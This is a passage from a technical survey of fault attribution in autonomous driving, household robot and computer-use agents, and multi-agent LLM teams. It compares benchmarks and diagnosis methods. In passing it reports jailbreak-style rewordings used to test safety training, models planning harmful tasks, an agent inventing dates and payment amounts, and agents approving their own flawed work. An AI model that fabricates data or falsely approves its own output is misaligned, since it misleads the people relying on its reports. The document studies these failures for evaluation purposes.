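The second formula rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Suppose 40 runs fail. The detector fails its check in 30 of them and the speed-sign classifier in 20, including 10 where both fail. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.50, which the formula rescales to 0.6 and 0.4.

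The published results include these values for α, with the other three classifiers at zero because the test images never triggered them:

| Distortion | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

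The shares that the formula defines should add up to one, but these numbers do not. They cannot be the unscaled contributions either, because at least one stage fails in every failed run, so those would add up to one or more. They may be error rates over all runs.

The detector has the highest value for all ten distortions, which suggests that it is the most sensitive stage. But its check is also stricter, because several conditions must hold for every object it still reports, while each classifier only has to repeat one label.

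The detector's check also has a serious gap, because it allows objects to disappear. If fog completely hides a speed sign, the remaining detections are still a subset of the original ones, so the detector passes. The speed-sign classifier then never runs, and SETA records the missing run as a fault in the classifier. A developer could then retrain the classifier even though it never received the sign.

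SETA defines a system failure as any stage failing its check, which makes premise 4 true by definition. It cannot detect a failure when every stage passes its check, such as the gap between 30 and 40 metres. It also counts a run as a failure when one stage's answer changes, even if the vehicle would still have behaved safely.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. An independent end-to-end test would make the scores more informative. If the detector failed its check in 60% of the runs in which the vehicle behaved dangerously, a developer would also need to know how often it failed in safe runs. If it failed in 60% of those too, the check would provide no evidence about which runs are dangerous.

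### When redundant outputs identify a faulty module

A moving car has no simulator and cannot wait 17 minutes for a diagnosis, but it can compare redundant outputs to look for faults. Antonante and colleagues study when such comparisons are enough to identify a faulty module, a property called diagnosability.

Suppose a laser detector and a camera detector each produce a list of obstacles, and a third module merges the two lists. The car compares the laser list with the camera list, and the camera list with the merged list. Assume a comparison fails whenever at least one of its lists is wrong, and the merging module can sometimes produce a correct list from a wrong input.

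| Faulty modules | Laser against camera | Camera against merged list |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Laser detector | Fail | Pass |
| Camera detector | Fail | Fail |
| Merging module | Pass | Fail |
| Laser detector and merging module | Fail | Fail |

If at most one module is faulty, the comparison results identify it. If two can be faulty, two failed comparisons might mean either that the camera detector is faulty or that both the laser detector and the merging module are. Antonante and colleagues' basic algorithm chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the results, so it would report the camera detector.

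A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every fault, provided there are no more than κ of them. Let *R*(*A*) be the set of all patterns of test results that the faults in *A* can produce. The condition is then

$$R(A) \cap R(B) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all different sets } A, B \text{ with at most } \kappa \text{ faults}$$

Two different sets of faults must never produce the same test results. This sets a minimum number of tests, because *T* pass-or-fail tests can produce only 2^*T* patterns of results. Ten modules with at most one fault have 11 possible states, so at least four tests are necessary. With up to two faults there are 56 states, which require at least six tests. These minimums alone do not guarantee a diagnosis, because the tests also have to compare the right outputs.

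Real comparisons are less reliable than the table assumes. If both detectors miss the same woman and the merged list omits her too, all three lists agree and both tests pass. Adding a third detector helps only if its mistakes differ from the others'. If two of the three detectors make the same mistake, the comparisons will wrongly identify the correct one as faulty. Diagnosability therefore depends on premise 3 as well as on the number of tests.

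*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) describes a related choice between two ways of checking for faults in automated shuttle buses. Checking a module against earlier data in the same chain assumes that the earlier data are right. Comparing independent sources avoids this assumption but points less directly to the faulty part.

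Comparing outputs is much less useful for planning than for perception, because two planners may pass a parked van on different sides and both be right. Antonante and colleagues' method works for perception because two obstacle lists for the same street should largely agree.

### When perception and planning are one network

HINT does not cover some newer driving systems, in which perception and planning are trained together as one neural network. Information passes through the network as long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, not from a specification, so a developer has no defined correct values to replace them with.

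Some joint networks still output boxes around the objects they detect, and engineers can check those. But the planning part may use other information inside the network, so a wrong box does not prove that perception caused a bad path, and correcting the box may not change the path.

Engineers can still treat the network as a single stage and check whether the camera images were sound, whether the network's path was safe and whether the controller followed it. They can also remove an object from a simulated scene, as Feng and colleagues did with the red truck, and see whether the path changes. This shows whether the network reacted to the object, but not which part of the network to repair.

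Some driving networks, called vision-language-action models, also explain their decisions in words. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models understand what influences the car. In one example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits by the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. Models must make such distinctions and predict the car's path if something were different, for example if the light were red.

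The team tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions and 1,000 altered situations. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the 13 scored below chance. Accuracy on the questions had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in predicting the path. When a question changed the situation, many models changed the path too much or barely changed it.

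This makes a model's explanation weak evidence of why it drove as it did. But the test described each change in words instead of showing it in the images, so a model that did not respond to the words "if the light were red" might still stop for a real red light. A correlation across 13 models also does not establish whether a particular explanation was true. If a car nearly hits a pedestrian and its network outputs the explanation that it was yielding to her, an engineer can test that explanation by removing her from a simulation of the scene. If the car's path stays the same, she was not influencing it.

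## Understanding, grounding and action in language-model agents

Unlike a jointly trained driving network, a language-model agent often writes down what it intends to do, so an evaluator can read the messages passed between its stages. To satisfy premise 1, the evaluator must also be able to tell correct messages from incorrect ones.

### From a request to a movement or a click

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent the household task of heating vegetables in a microwave that already had an aluminium can inside, and ran its plans on a robot arm. Understanding should produce the goal and, ideally, the rule that the microwave must not run with metal inside. After grounding locates the microwave and the vegetables, the action stage receives a plan, such as taking out the can, putting in the vegetables and switching on the microwave.

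A computer task passes through similar steps. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes SeeAct, a web agent given tasks such as "Rent a truck with the lowest rate". The model looks at a screenshot and describes its next action in words, for example clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. The grounding step then has to find that button among the page's elements, and one example page had 423 of them. The browser then receives the element, the operation (click, type or select) and any text to enter.

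The final message is the easiest to check, because the browser either received the right button or did not. Plans are harder to check because more than one can be correct. For example, the robot could take out the can before or after fetching the vegetables.

### Agents with separate models and agents with one

Some computer agents pair a general model that plans with a smaller one trained to find things on the screen. The planner sends a sentence, such as "click the Save button", and the second model returns coordinates. An engineer can read and correct the sentence, or replace either model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, note that such sentences can lose spatial and contextual information. If a screen has two Save buttons, the planner may have meant the left one without specifying it. The second model can then return coordinates for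 the wrong button, even though they fit the sentence it received.

Attributing a fault to a stage works best when the message between stages has a fixed form. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planner that works from a structured description of the scene. All 149 plans it returned ran without violating a precondition. Most of the remaining failures came from an earlier step, where the system linked a phrase to the wrong object or place.

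Other agents use one model for everything. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, study phone agents in which a model receives the task and screenshot *x*, writes some reasoning *z* and then writes an action *a*:

$$\pi(z, a \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The same network computes both factors, and the action depends directly on the screenshot as well as on the reasoning, so the two factors are separate stages only in the evaluator's description. The researchers' program looks for the "plan" in the last four sentences of the reasoning. If those sentences contain no explicit next step, the program has no plan to check. Sometimes the model writes that it will tap a "+" button and then issues a command to launch an app. An evaluator can establish that the stated plan and the command differ, but the agent has no planning component that a supplier could have certified or an engineer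 could replace.

### Good plans that the robot cannot execute

*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) divides household agents into perception, planning and action. Its benchmark has 45 simulated rooms, 450 ordinary instructions, 1,350 hazardous ones and 8,100 versions of the hazardous ones reworded to get past a model's safety training. One model perceives and plans, and a separate adapter, also driven by a language model, translates the plan into simulator commands.

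Each stage has its own reference. For perception, it is the simulator's list of objects, and the score is the proportion of them that the model identified. GPT-4 judges whether the plan is complete and coherent. The action stage passes if the plan runs in the simulator without a critical failure. These are the results for ordinary instructions:

| Model | Objects identified | Acceptable plan | Plan executed |
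|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 100% | 92.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 86.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 100% | 95.3% | 67.3% |

Failures seem to concentrate in the action stage, most of all for GLM, which produced about 414 acceptable plans but completed 21 tasks. But Gemini had the lowest-rated plans and the best execution rate, so the judge's criteria for a good plan may differ from what the simulator needs. Liu and colleagues mention commands that the simulator does not support and objects in the wrong state. For example, a plan to put an apple in the fridge might leave out opening the door. GPT-4 could reasonably accept that plan, since a person would open the door without being told. When the command fails, engineers could disagree about whether the plan should have included the step or the adapter should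 have added it. A contract between planner and adapter would have to settle this in advance.

The perception score is also easy to satisfy, because it does not penalise a model for reporting objects that are not there and does not cover whether the microwave is empty. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that AGENTSAFE also does not fully cover harmless requests that require the agent to remove a danger, such as heating vegetables when there is a can in the microwave.

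When instructions are hazardous, a failure in the action stage can make the robot safer. Gemini produced plans for 62.7% of the instructions to harm people but executed only 0.2%, or one in 450. This robot would look almost harmless in an end-to-end test. As with the car whose two errors cancelled, repairing one stage could make the robot more dangerous, because a better adapter would let it carry out more of its harmful plans.

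AGENTSAFE has no separate stage for understanding. When Liu and colleagues gave GLM reworded instructions to harm people, it refused 58%, produced a valid plan for 1%, and did neither for the other 41%. GLM may have misread the instructions in this last group, or understood them but planned badly, and the scores do not show which.

### Stages inferred from the type of task

*SafeMind* includes the understanding stage, but it does not examine each stage's output. It sorts 5,558 pairs of instructions and images into four types of task, each representing one stage. The reference answer is a written requirement, such as that the agent must refuse, do one thing before another, or finish within a given number of steps. GPT-4 compares the agent's final list of actions with that requirement. The table gives the share of safe responses for GPT-4o alone and for GPT-4o inside an agent with three added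 safety modules.

| Type of task | Stage it stands for | Example | GPT-4o alone | With safety modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instruction | Understanding | Pour hot water near the dog | 10.3% | 58.1% |
| Hazard in the scene | Perception | Turn on a microwave with a cat inside | 19.1% | 72.8% |
| Steps in an unsafe order | Planning | Turn on the stove before filling the pot | 61.1% | 78.5% |
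| Explicit safety requirement | Action | Add the oil within two steps of turning on the stove | 89.7% | 92.5% |

Only the last type of task states the safety requirement in the instruction. In the other three, the model has to infer it. This difference is a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's results than the view that each type of task isolates one stage, which would make understanding its weakest stage and action its strongest.

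The cat in the microwave illustrates the problem. GPT-4o may have overlooked the cat, or it may have recognised the cat and still switched the microwave on. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) defines this kind of case more carefully. Let *h* be 1 if the available information is enough to conclude that an instruction is unsafe. With *I* for the instruction, *K* for general knowledge and *O* for what the agent observes, a hazard lies in the scene if

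$$h(I, K) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad h(I, K, O) = 1$$

The paper's example is a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The definition specifies where the necessary information is, but not which stage failed to use it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports evidence about which stage fails. When a household agent had to describe the objects and their positions before planning, safety hardly improved. Even with an accurate picture of the scene, the agent often did not anticipate that its next action would create a hazard.

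The safety modules provide more evidence that the four types overlap. One module guides the plan, another checks the plan against the scene, and the third checks the actions. Each module the developers added improved safety on all four types of task. A module that corrected only one stage should have helped mainly with one type.

### Safety rules, plans and trajectories

Zhan and colleagues use a stricter kind of reference answer. They write each safety rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The rule for the microwave is

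$$G\big(\text{On}(\text{microwave}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{HasMetal}(\text{microwave})\big)$$

*G* means "at every moment", so the formula requires that there is never metal in the microwave while it is on. In the first test, a model translates a rule from English into a formula, and a program checks whether it is logically equivalent to the reference. In the second, the model writes a plan and the program checks it against the rules. In the third, the agent acts in a simulator. Researchers run each task five times and merge the runs into a tree of possible outcomes, and the program checks every branch for violations. The researchers have since added newer models, including GPT-5.5.

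| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |

Failures concentrate in the trajectories. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of them to details such as the coordinates a model gives the controller, and to controllers without their own safety checks. That is plausible, since a plan to put a phone on the counter doesn't specify how close to the sink the phone ends up. But the plans were for tasks in one simulator, VirtualHome, and the trajectories came from different tasks in another, AI2-THOR. The drop from 96.5% to 34.9% therefore combines the effect of acting with the effect of changing the tasks. To separate the two effects, researchers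 would have to check the plan and the trajectory of the same run.

The translation test is only a proxy for understanding, because a model that writes a faulty formula for a rule, such as not microwaving a can, may still understand the rule. Models had the most trouble with rules that forbid a state under some condition, such as having paper near the stove while it is on. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 wrote safe plans 91.2% of the time when it received the rules as formulas, 90.6% when it received them in English and 82.2% when it received no rules.

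Zhan and colleagues tested image-based agents only on trajectories, because such agents do not usually produce a plan in a form the program could check. For these agents, the first two stages have no output to compare with a reference.

The program's advantage is consistency. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge instead, recognised 95% of the safe trajectories but misjudged nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or pointing to the wrong part. AGENTSAFE and SafeMind both use GPT-4 as a judge. Their judging tasks are different, so this error rate does not apply to them, but their scores need a similar check.

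### Supplying perfect grounding

Computer agents allow a cleaner experiment, because a person can take over one stage. In the SeeAct study, GPT-4V described each step in words and a human annotator identified the matching page element, which is ideal substitution applied to grounding. On 90 tasks on live websites, the agent completed 51.1% with human grounding and 37.8% with the best automatic method, a difference of 12 tasks. The other 44 tasks failed even with human grounding, so by elimination most of those failures came from planning.

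The elimination depends on whether the annotator repaired vague plans. If the model wrote "click the search button" on a page with two search buttons, a person could pick the sensible one, and the experiment would then count a planning error as a grounding error.

Grounding has improved greatly since GPT-4V. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small targets in screenshots of professional software. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), published when many models were still poor at locating buttons, found that task success rose roughly in line with grounding accuracy and called grounding the main bottleneck.

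Zhang and colleagues tested this relationship in 2026. They used GPT-5.4 as the planner to write every instruction and changed only the model that located the target. They measured success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, with a limit of 30 actions per task. Their own grounding test, CUActSpot, includes dragging and drawing as well as clicking.

| Grounding model | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot | OSWorld tasks completed |
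|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 63.6% | 44.1% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3% | 44.4% | 42.4% |

The two models with the best ScreenSpot-Pro scores completed the fewest tasks. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only single clicks on standard controls, and models score better if they know what a particular program's icons look like. Real desktop work also involves selecting text and dragging the corners of table cells, so premise 2 fails here. CUActSpot predicts the results better, but its developers also built Phi-Ground-Any, and four models are too few to establish a correlation. The comparison does show that a model can have a large lead on a well-known grounding test and still do worse on whole tasks.

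Even for plain clicking, a score applies only to the kind of image tested. *GlassGround* (2026) tested models on screens filmed with wearable cameras. The gap between the best and worst of ten open models was 4.3 percentage points on clean screenshots and 16.3 points on the camera images.

*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) tested the opposite substitution by giving GPT-5.4 step-by-step procedures for 176 tasks, including menu paths and how to save the result. Success rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. This suggests that GPT-5.4 could already produce most of the procedures itself. Planning could still account for some failures, because an agent with a written procedure has to keep track of its place and detect when a step has gone wrong.

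### Ambiguous requests, wrong plans and recovered errors

"Rent a truck with the lowest rate" has at least two reasonable readings. One truck might cost $20 a day plus a charge per mile, and another $60 a day with unlimited miles. The first has the lower daily rate, but the second is cheaper on a long trip. If the reference answer is the first truck, an agent that chooses the second fails, and the evaluator may record a grounding error because the agent clicked the wrong button. Tasks are harder when instructions leave things unsaid. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), six phone agents completed 59.3% of tasks with explicit instructions and 40.7% with implicit ones. An evaluator has to decide which readings were acceptable before attributing such failures to understanding.

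Scoring an agent against a reference plan can understate its ability. Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct on recorded websites, where each step had to match what an annotator had done, and on live sites. With human grounding, it completed 13.3% of tasks on the recorded sites and 51.1% on the live ones, largely because a task can have several workable plans and the recording contains only one. Step scores can also rank models in the wrong order. FLAN-T5, a small model trained on such recordings, got 53.5% of steps right in one test, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4, but on live sites it completed eight of the 90 tasks and GPT-4 completed 12.

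Some reference plans do not work. *LERa* (2025) describes an agent that followed the official plans for ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, and carried out every action as well as the simulator allowed. It succeeded only about 75% of the time. The plans did not account for objects hidden in containers, so an agent fetching a knife might go to an empty drawer.

A wrong click may also correctly carry out a wrong plan. *Tactile* (2026) observes that agents working from screenshots merge the decisions about which object to act on, which movement to make and what would confirm success. An evaluator with only the click's coordinates cannot tell which of these decisions was wrong. One error can also lead to others. In an example from *OS-Marathon* (2026), an agent made a planning error while filling in records, then invented a plausible date and payment amount. Each invented entry fails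 its own check, although the decisive error was the earlier one in planning.

Cai and colleagues separate plan from action by holding the plan fixed. They found 23 cases in which their original model had stated a valid next step and then launched an app instead. They gave the model the same screenshot and its own reasoning, and had it write the action again. It chose the right action in 13 cases, and in all 23 after training aimed at this fault. The 13 successes before training complicate fault localisation, because the same model had failed earlier with the same plan. An investigator who reran only one of those 13 cases might conclude that the action stage was working correctly.

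Agents can also recover from their own errors, so a failed check early in a run may not matter. GPT-4V noticed that it had entered a phone number in an invalid format and went back to correct it. An agent's ability to notice errors may therefore be more informative than the number it makes. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) checked by hand how accurately one agent judged the effect of each of its actions. Across task categories, this accuracy correlated with task success at 0.86. Easy categories could raise both figures, so the correlation does not prove that better self-checking causes success.

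Self-checking is also far from reliable on long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 such tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports a best completion rate of 20.6%. *StateAct* (2026) reports an audit of 79 imperfect runs on these tasks. The largest group, 38 runs, involved a wrong value or a misread instruction. The agent's final check examined 76 of the 79 runs and wrongly approved 68 of those.

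### Whether a stage score predicts safety

*SafetyALFRED* (2026) tested whether models that were asked to identify hazards in household scenes would also deal with those hazards when planning tasks. Every model was much better at identifying hazards than at removing them, and the gap was generally wider for larger models. Models also reported hazards that did not exist, then usually ignored the objects involved when acting. The paper concludes that recognising hazards is a poor proxy for mitigating them.

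Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that the closer a stage is to physical action, the less well the previous stage predicts its safety. They found that models that translate rules more accurately also write safer plans. In their table of five models, the rank correlation between those two scores is 0.9, but between safe plans and safe trajectories it is only 0.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first on plans and third on trajectories, while GPT-5.5 ranked fourth on plans and first on trajectories. The true correlation between plans and trajectories could be much higher, because the table covers few models and the simulator changed. Even so, choosing the model with the safest plans would not have identified the one with the safest trajectories.

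AGENTSAFE's perception score cannot predict anything about ordinary tasks, because all five models scored 100%. *CAPSafe* (2026) describes the home in text, removing perception and low-level control to study a model's judgement about hazards in isolation. A robot whose model passes could still fail to notice a hazard.

### Using stage scores for repair

Developers can reply that they do not need a stage score to predict safety, as long as it points to something worth fixing. The phone agents in PACT support this. Ordinary training penalises the whole response when the action is wrong, including any correct plan in it. Cai and colleagues used their diagnosis to find responses with a correct plan and a wrong action, then trained the model to change the action without penalising the plan. They compared four versions of the training on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks:

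| Training | Action matches stated plan | Grounding score | Phone tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 91.8% | 70 |
| Corrects wrong actions, whatever the plan | 80.0% | 96.0% | 71 |
| Corrects wrong actions only after a correct plan | 86.4% | 95.4% | 73 |
| Also protects the correct plan | 89.7% | 96.0% | 80 |

Correcting actions without checking the plan raised the grounding score by four points and led to one more completed task. Using the diagnosis and protecting the plan led to ten more. An agent's actions can also match a bad plan, so Cai and colleagues checked the plans separately. In 24 cases where the last two versions both acted as they had said they would, one had a correct plan in 13 and the other in 18.

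Repair also worked for household robots. SafeMind's modules raised GPT-4o's average safety rate from 37.2% to 71.9%. However, its four types of task do not isolate the stages, and some of the gain may come from 300 safety rules that the developers drew from other tasks in the same benchmark. Zhan and colleagues told an agent exactly where its run broke a rule and let it try again up to three times. The share of safe trajectories rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points when a language model provided the criticism. In one run, the agent left a metal spoon in the microwave, then took it out on the second attempt.

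In each of these cases, the developers tested the repaired agent on whole tasks. Without that test, a stage score can mislead them. Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-Ground-Any further on screenshots of common software, and its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but its score on their broader test of clicking, dragging and drawing fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. A stage score is also a poor guide once the stage no longer limits the agent, as with the procedures that gained GPT-5.4 one task.

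A certificate has to support a decision without further testing. Two of the phone agents in PACT have the same grounding score, 96.01%, but one completes 71 tasks and the other 80. A buyer who required 96% grounding would have accepted both.

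## Finding the step at which an agent went wrong

If a phone agent completes 71 of 116 tasks, its developer has 45 failed runs to explain. Failure attribution means reading the transcript of a failed run and identifying the step responsible and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it. Most of the research concerns teams of agents, in which an orchestrator plans the work and directs other agents that browse the web, read files or run code. The developer can read the agents' messages but usually has no simulator to supply the correct messages.

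### Two targets in one transcript

Suppose a manager asks a team of agents to email a client the sales total for July, which is €52,900.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the reader for the July total |
| 2 | Reader | Reads the June column by mistake and reports €48,200 |
| 3 | Writer | Drafts an email with €48,200 |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the draft without opening the spreadsheet, although its job is to compare the figures |
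| 5 | Sender | Sends whatever the checker has approved |

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 2, so the reader is responsible. Correcting step 4 would also have worked if the team had then gone back to the spreadsheet, but step 2 came earlier.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the target for their TraceElephant dataset differently, as the first step after which every possible continuation fails. Here that is step 4, and the checker is responsible, because the run could still have succeeded after step 2 if the checker had noticed the wrong figure. They give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it, and they attribute the failure to the verifier.

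Both answers are useful. Repairing the reader prevents this mistake, and repairing the checker would catch it along with wrong figures from other sources. But a method that is good at finding the step that made a mistake may be poor at finding the step that should have caught it.

A run can also have no decisive error. If the sender had also used the wrong client's address, correcting only step 2 or only step 5 would not have saved the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. With both errors, step 2 would still be the origin.

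### Who&When

Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs on tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and the other 126 from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically. Experts read each transcript, labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, and settled disagreements by discussion.

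The benchmark came with three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- All at once: the model reads the whole transcript and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the error.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then repeats the process on that half.

In Liao and colleagues' comparison, these methods found the right step in 5 to 7% of the hand-designed team's runs, where a random choice would be right 4% of the time. On the automatic teams' shorter runs, they found it in 16 to 18%, slightly below the 19% expected from a random choice. Naming the agent was easier, and the all-at-once method did so correctly in 48% and 60% of runs.

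Part of the difficulty came from the prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the transcript and added a short reminder of the human annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-designed team's runs rose from 6% to 24%, in a test that also supplied the correct answer to the task.

### The best results in 2026

Liao and colleagues' own method, EMFA, reached 32.8% and 50.0% in October 2026 with GPT-4o, by then an old model. The same month, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported results from asking much newer models directly. The table compares step accuracy for these and for *AgenTracer*, a small model trained for attribution.

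| Method | Model | Hand-designed team | Automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| All at once | GPT-4o | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.7% | 52.4% |

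Asking a recent model a plain question therefore works about as well as using an elaborate method with an old one. The ranking among the last four rows means little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 runs, so 39.3% would be 11 runs out of 28, against 19 out of 58 for EMFA. Liao and colleagues tried EMFA with three other models, but not with the models in the last three rows.

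The methods in the table work from the transcript without the correct answer to the task. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracy up to 8.27% better than earlier methods, but its program uses the correct answer. Anyone who knows that the July total is €52,900 will find the reader's mistake much faster. On TraceElephant, withholding the answer lowered step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1% for the same method.

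Some versions of the task are much easier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,000 failed runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested only on runs by teams of agents, leaving out the single-agent runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated".

### AgentRx: checking each step against constraints

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, break the judgement into smaller checks. Their program works in five stages:

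1. It converts the logs of different systems into one format.
2. It has a language model write general constraints from the descriptions of the agent's tools and, where one exists, the policy that the agent must follow.
3. At each step, it adds constraints that follow from the task and from what has happened so far.
4. It checks the constraints that apply to that step, using code where possible and a language model otherwise, and logs each violation with the evidence.
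5. A language model reads the transcript and the log, and names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It may overrule the log.

Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In the email example, the guard could be "this step reports a total from the spreadsheet" and the assertion "the total equals the sum of the July column". The program would skip step 1, where the guard is false, and log a violation at step 2. In a very similar example from Barke and colleagues, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, but recounting the options in the shop's data, as part of a constraint check, gave a different number.

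They tested the program on 170 failed runs they had labelled by hand. The table compares it with the same language model reading the transcript without the constraints.

| Type of run | Median steps | Model alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

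Barke and colleagues' headline result is that AgentRx improves on an adapted Who&When prompt by an average of 75%. Its gains over the model alone are 2 to 13 percentage points. The table gives results for the best of several AgentRx versions for each type of run. For cloud incidents, the best version used a checklist of questions about types of failure and no violation log.

Later events in the log can also divert the diagnosis from the original mistake. In one run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked a request as a result of this mistake, and the program concentrated on the blocked request. Diagnosing a run costs about 18 cents with the cheaper version of AgentRx and 5 cents with the model alone, while a human annotator needed 20 to 24 minutes.

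Barke and colleagues' annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent *did not* recover, whether or not it could have. In the email example that is step 2, although the team could still have recovered at step 4. Barke and colleagues call this the first unrecoverable failure, which sounds like Chen and colleagues' target but is defined differently.

### EMFA: tracing how an error spread

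EMFA starts from the end of the run and works backwards. In the email example, it would proceed as follows:

1. **Find where the failure became visible.** A language model works out from the request what a successful result requires, then finds the step that delivered the result. Here that is the email at step 5.
2. **Map the flow of information.** The model records which steps used the output of which earlier steps. The email used the draft from step 3, which used the figure from step 2.
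3. **Trace the error.** The program follows these links back from the email, then goes forward through the same steps and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. It separately looks for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
4. **Choose suspects.** It keeps at most two steps from the trace and two from the loops. The writer at step 3 only passed on a wrong figure, so it should drop out.
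5. **Test the suspects.** The model judges whether a minimal correction to each suspect would have led to success. Correcting the reader would have, so the program names step 2.

In its last stage, the program uses a language model to predict how the corrected run would go, without rerunning anything. Who&When's annotators imagined the corrected run in much the same way.

Both kinds of suspect improve accuracy. Without the loops, step accuracy on the automatic teams' runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. With only the loops, step accuracy on the hand-designed team's runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. On the hand-designed team's runs, the method beat the best earlier one by only 3.45 points, or two runs out of 58.

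GPT-4o also did better in EMFA than three other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reached 40.5% on the automatic teams. The developers may have fitted their prompts to GPT-4o. EMFA contains rules for common disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules may help EMFA match the annotators' conventions as much as they help it find causes.

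### What small models encode but do not report

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether a model has information that its answers leave out. They gave Who&When transcripts to seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the activations at the labelled step from those at other steps. On a new transcript, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

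The probe beat the best of three prompts for every model on both parts of the benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found 14.3% of the steps in the automatic teams' runs and the probe found 47.6%. On the hand-designed team's runs the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

Zheng and colleagues narrowed the gap with a method called grafting, which uses attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. They used labelled runs to find heads that tended to focus on the failing step, and also found the heads with the most influence on the number the model gives as its answer. For a new transcript, the program picks a step by a vote among the first group, then pushes the second group towards that step's number. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30.2% and 10.7%.

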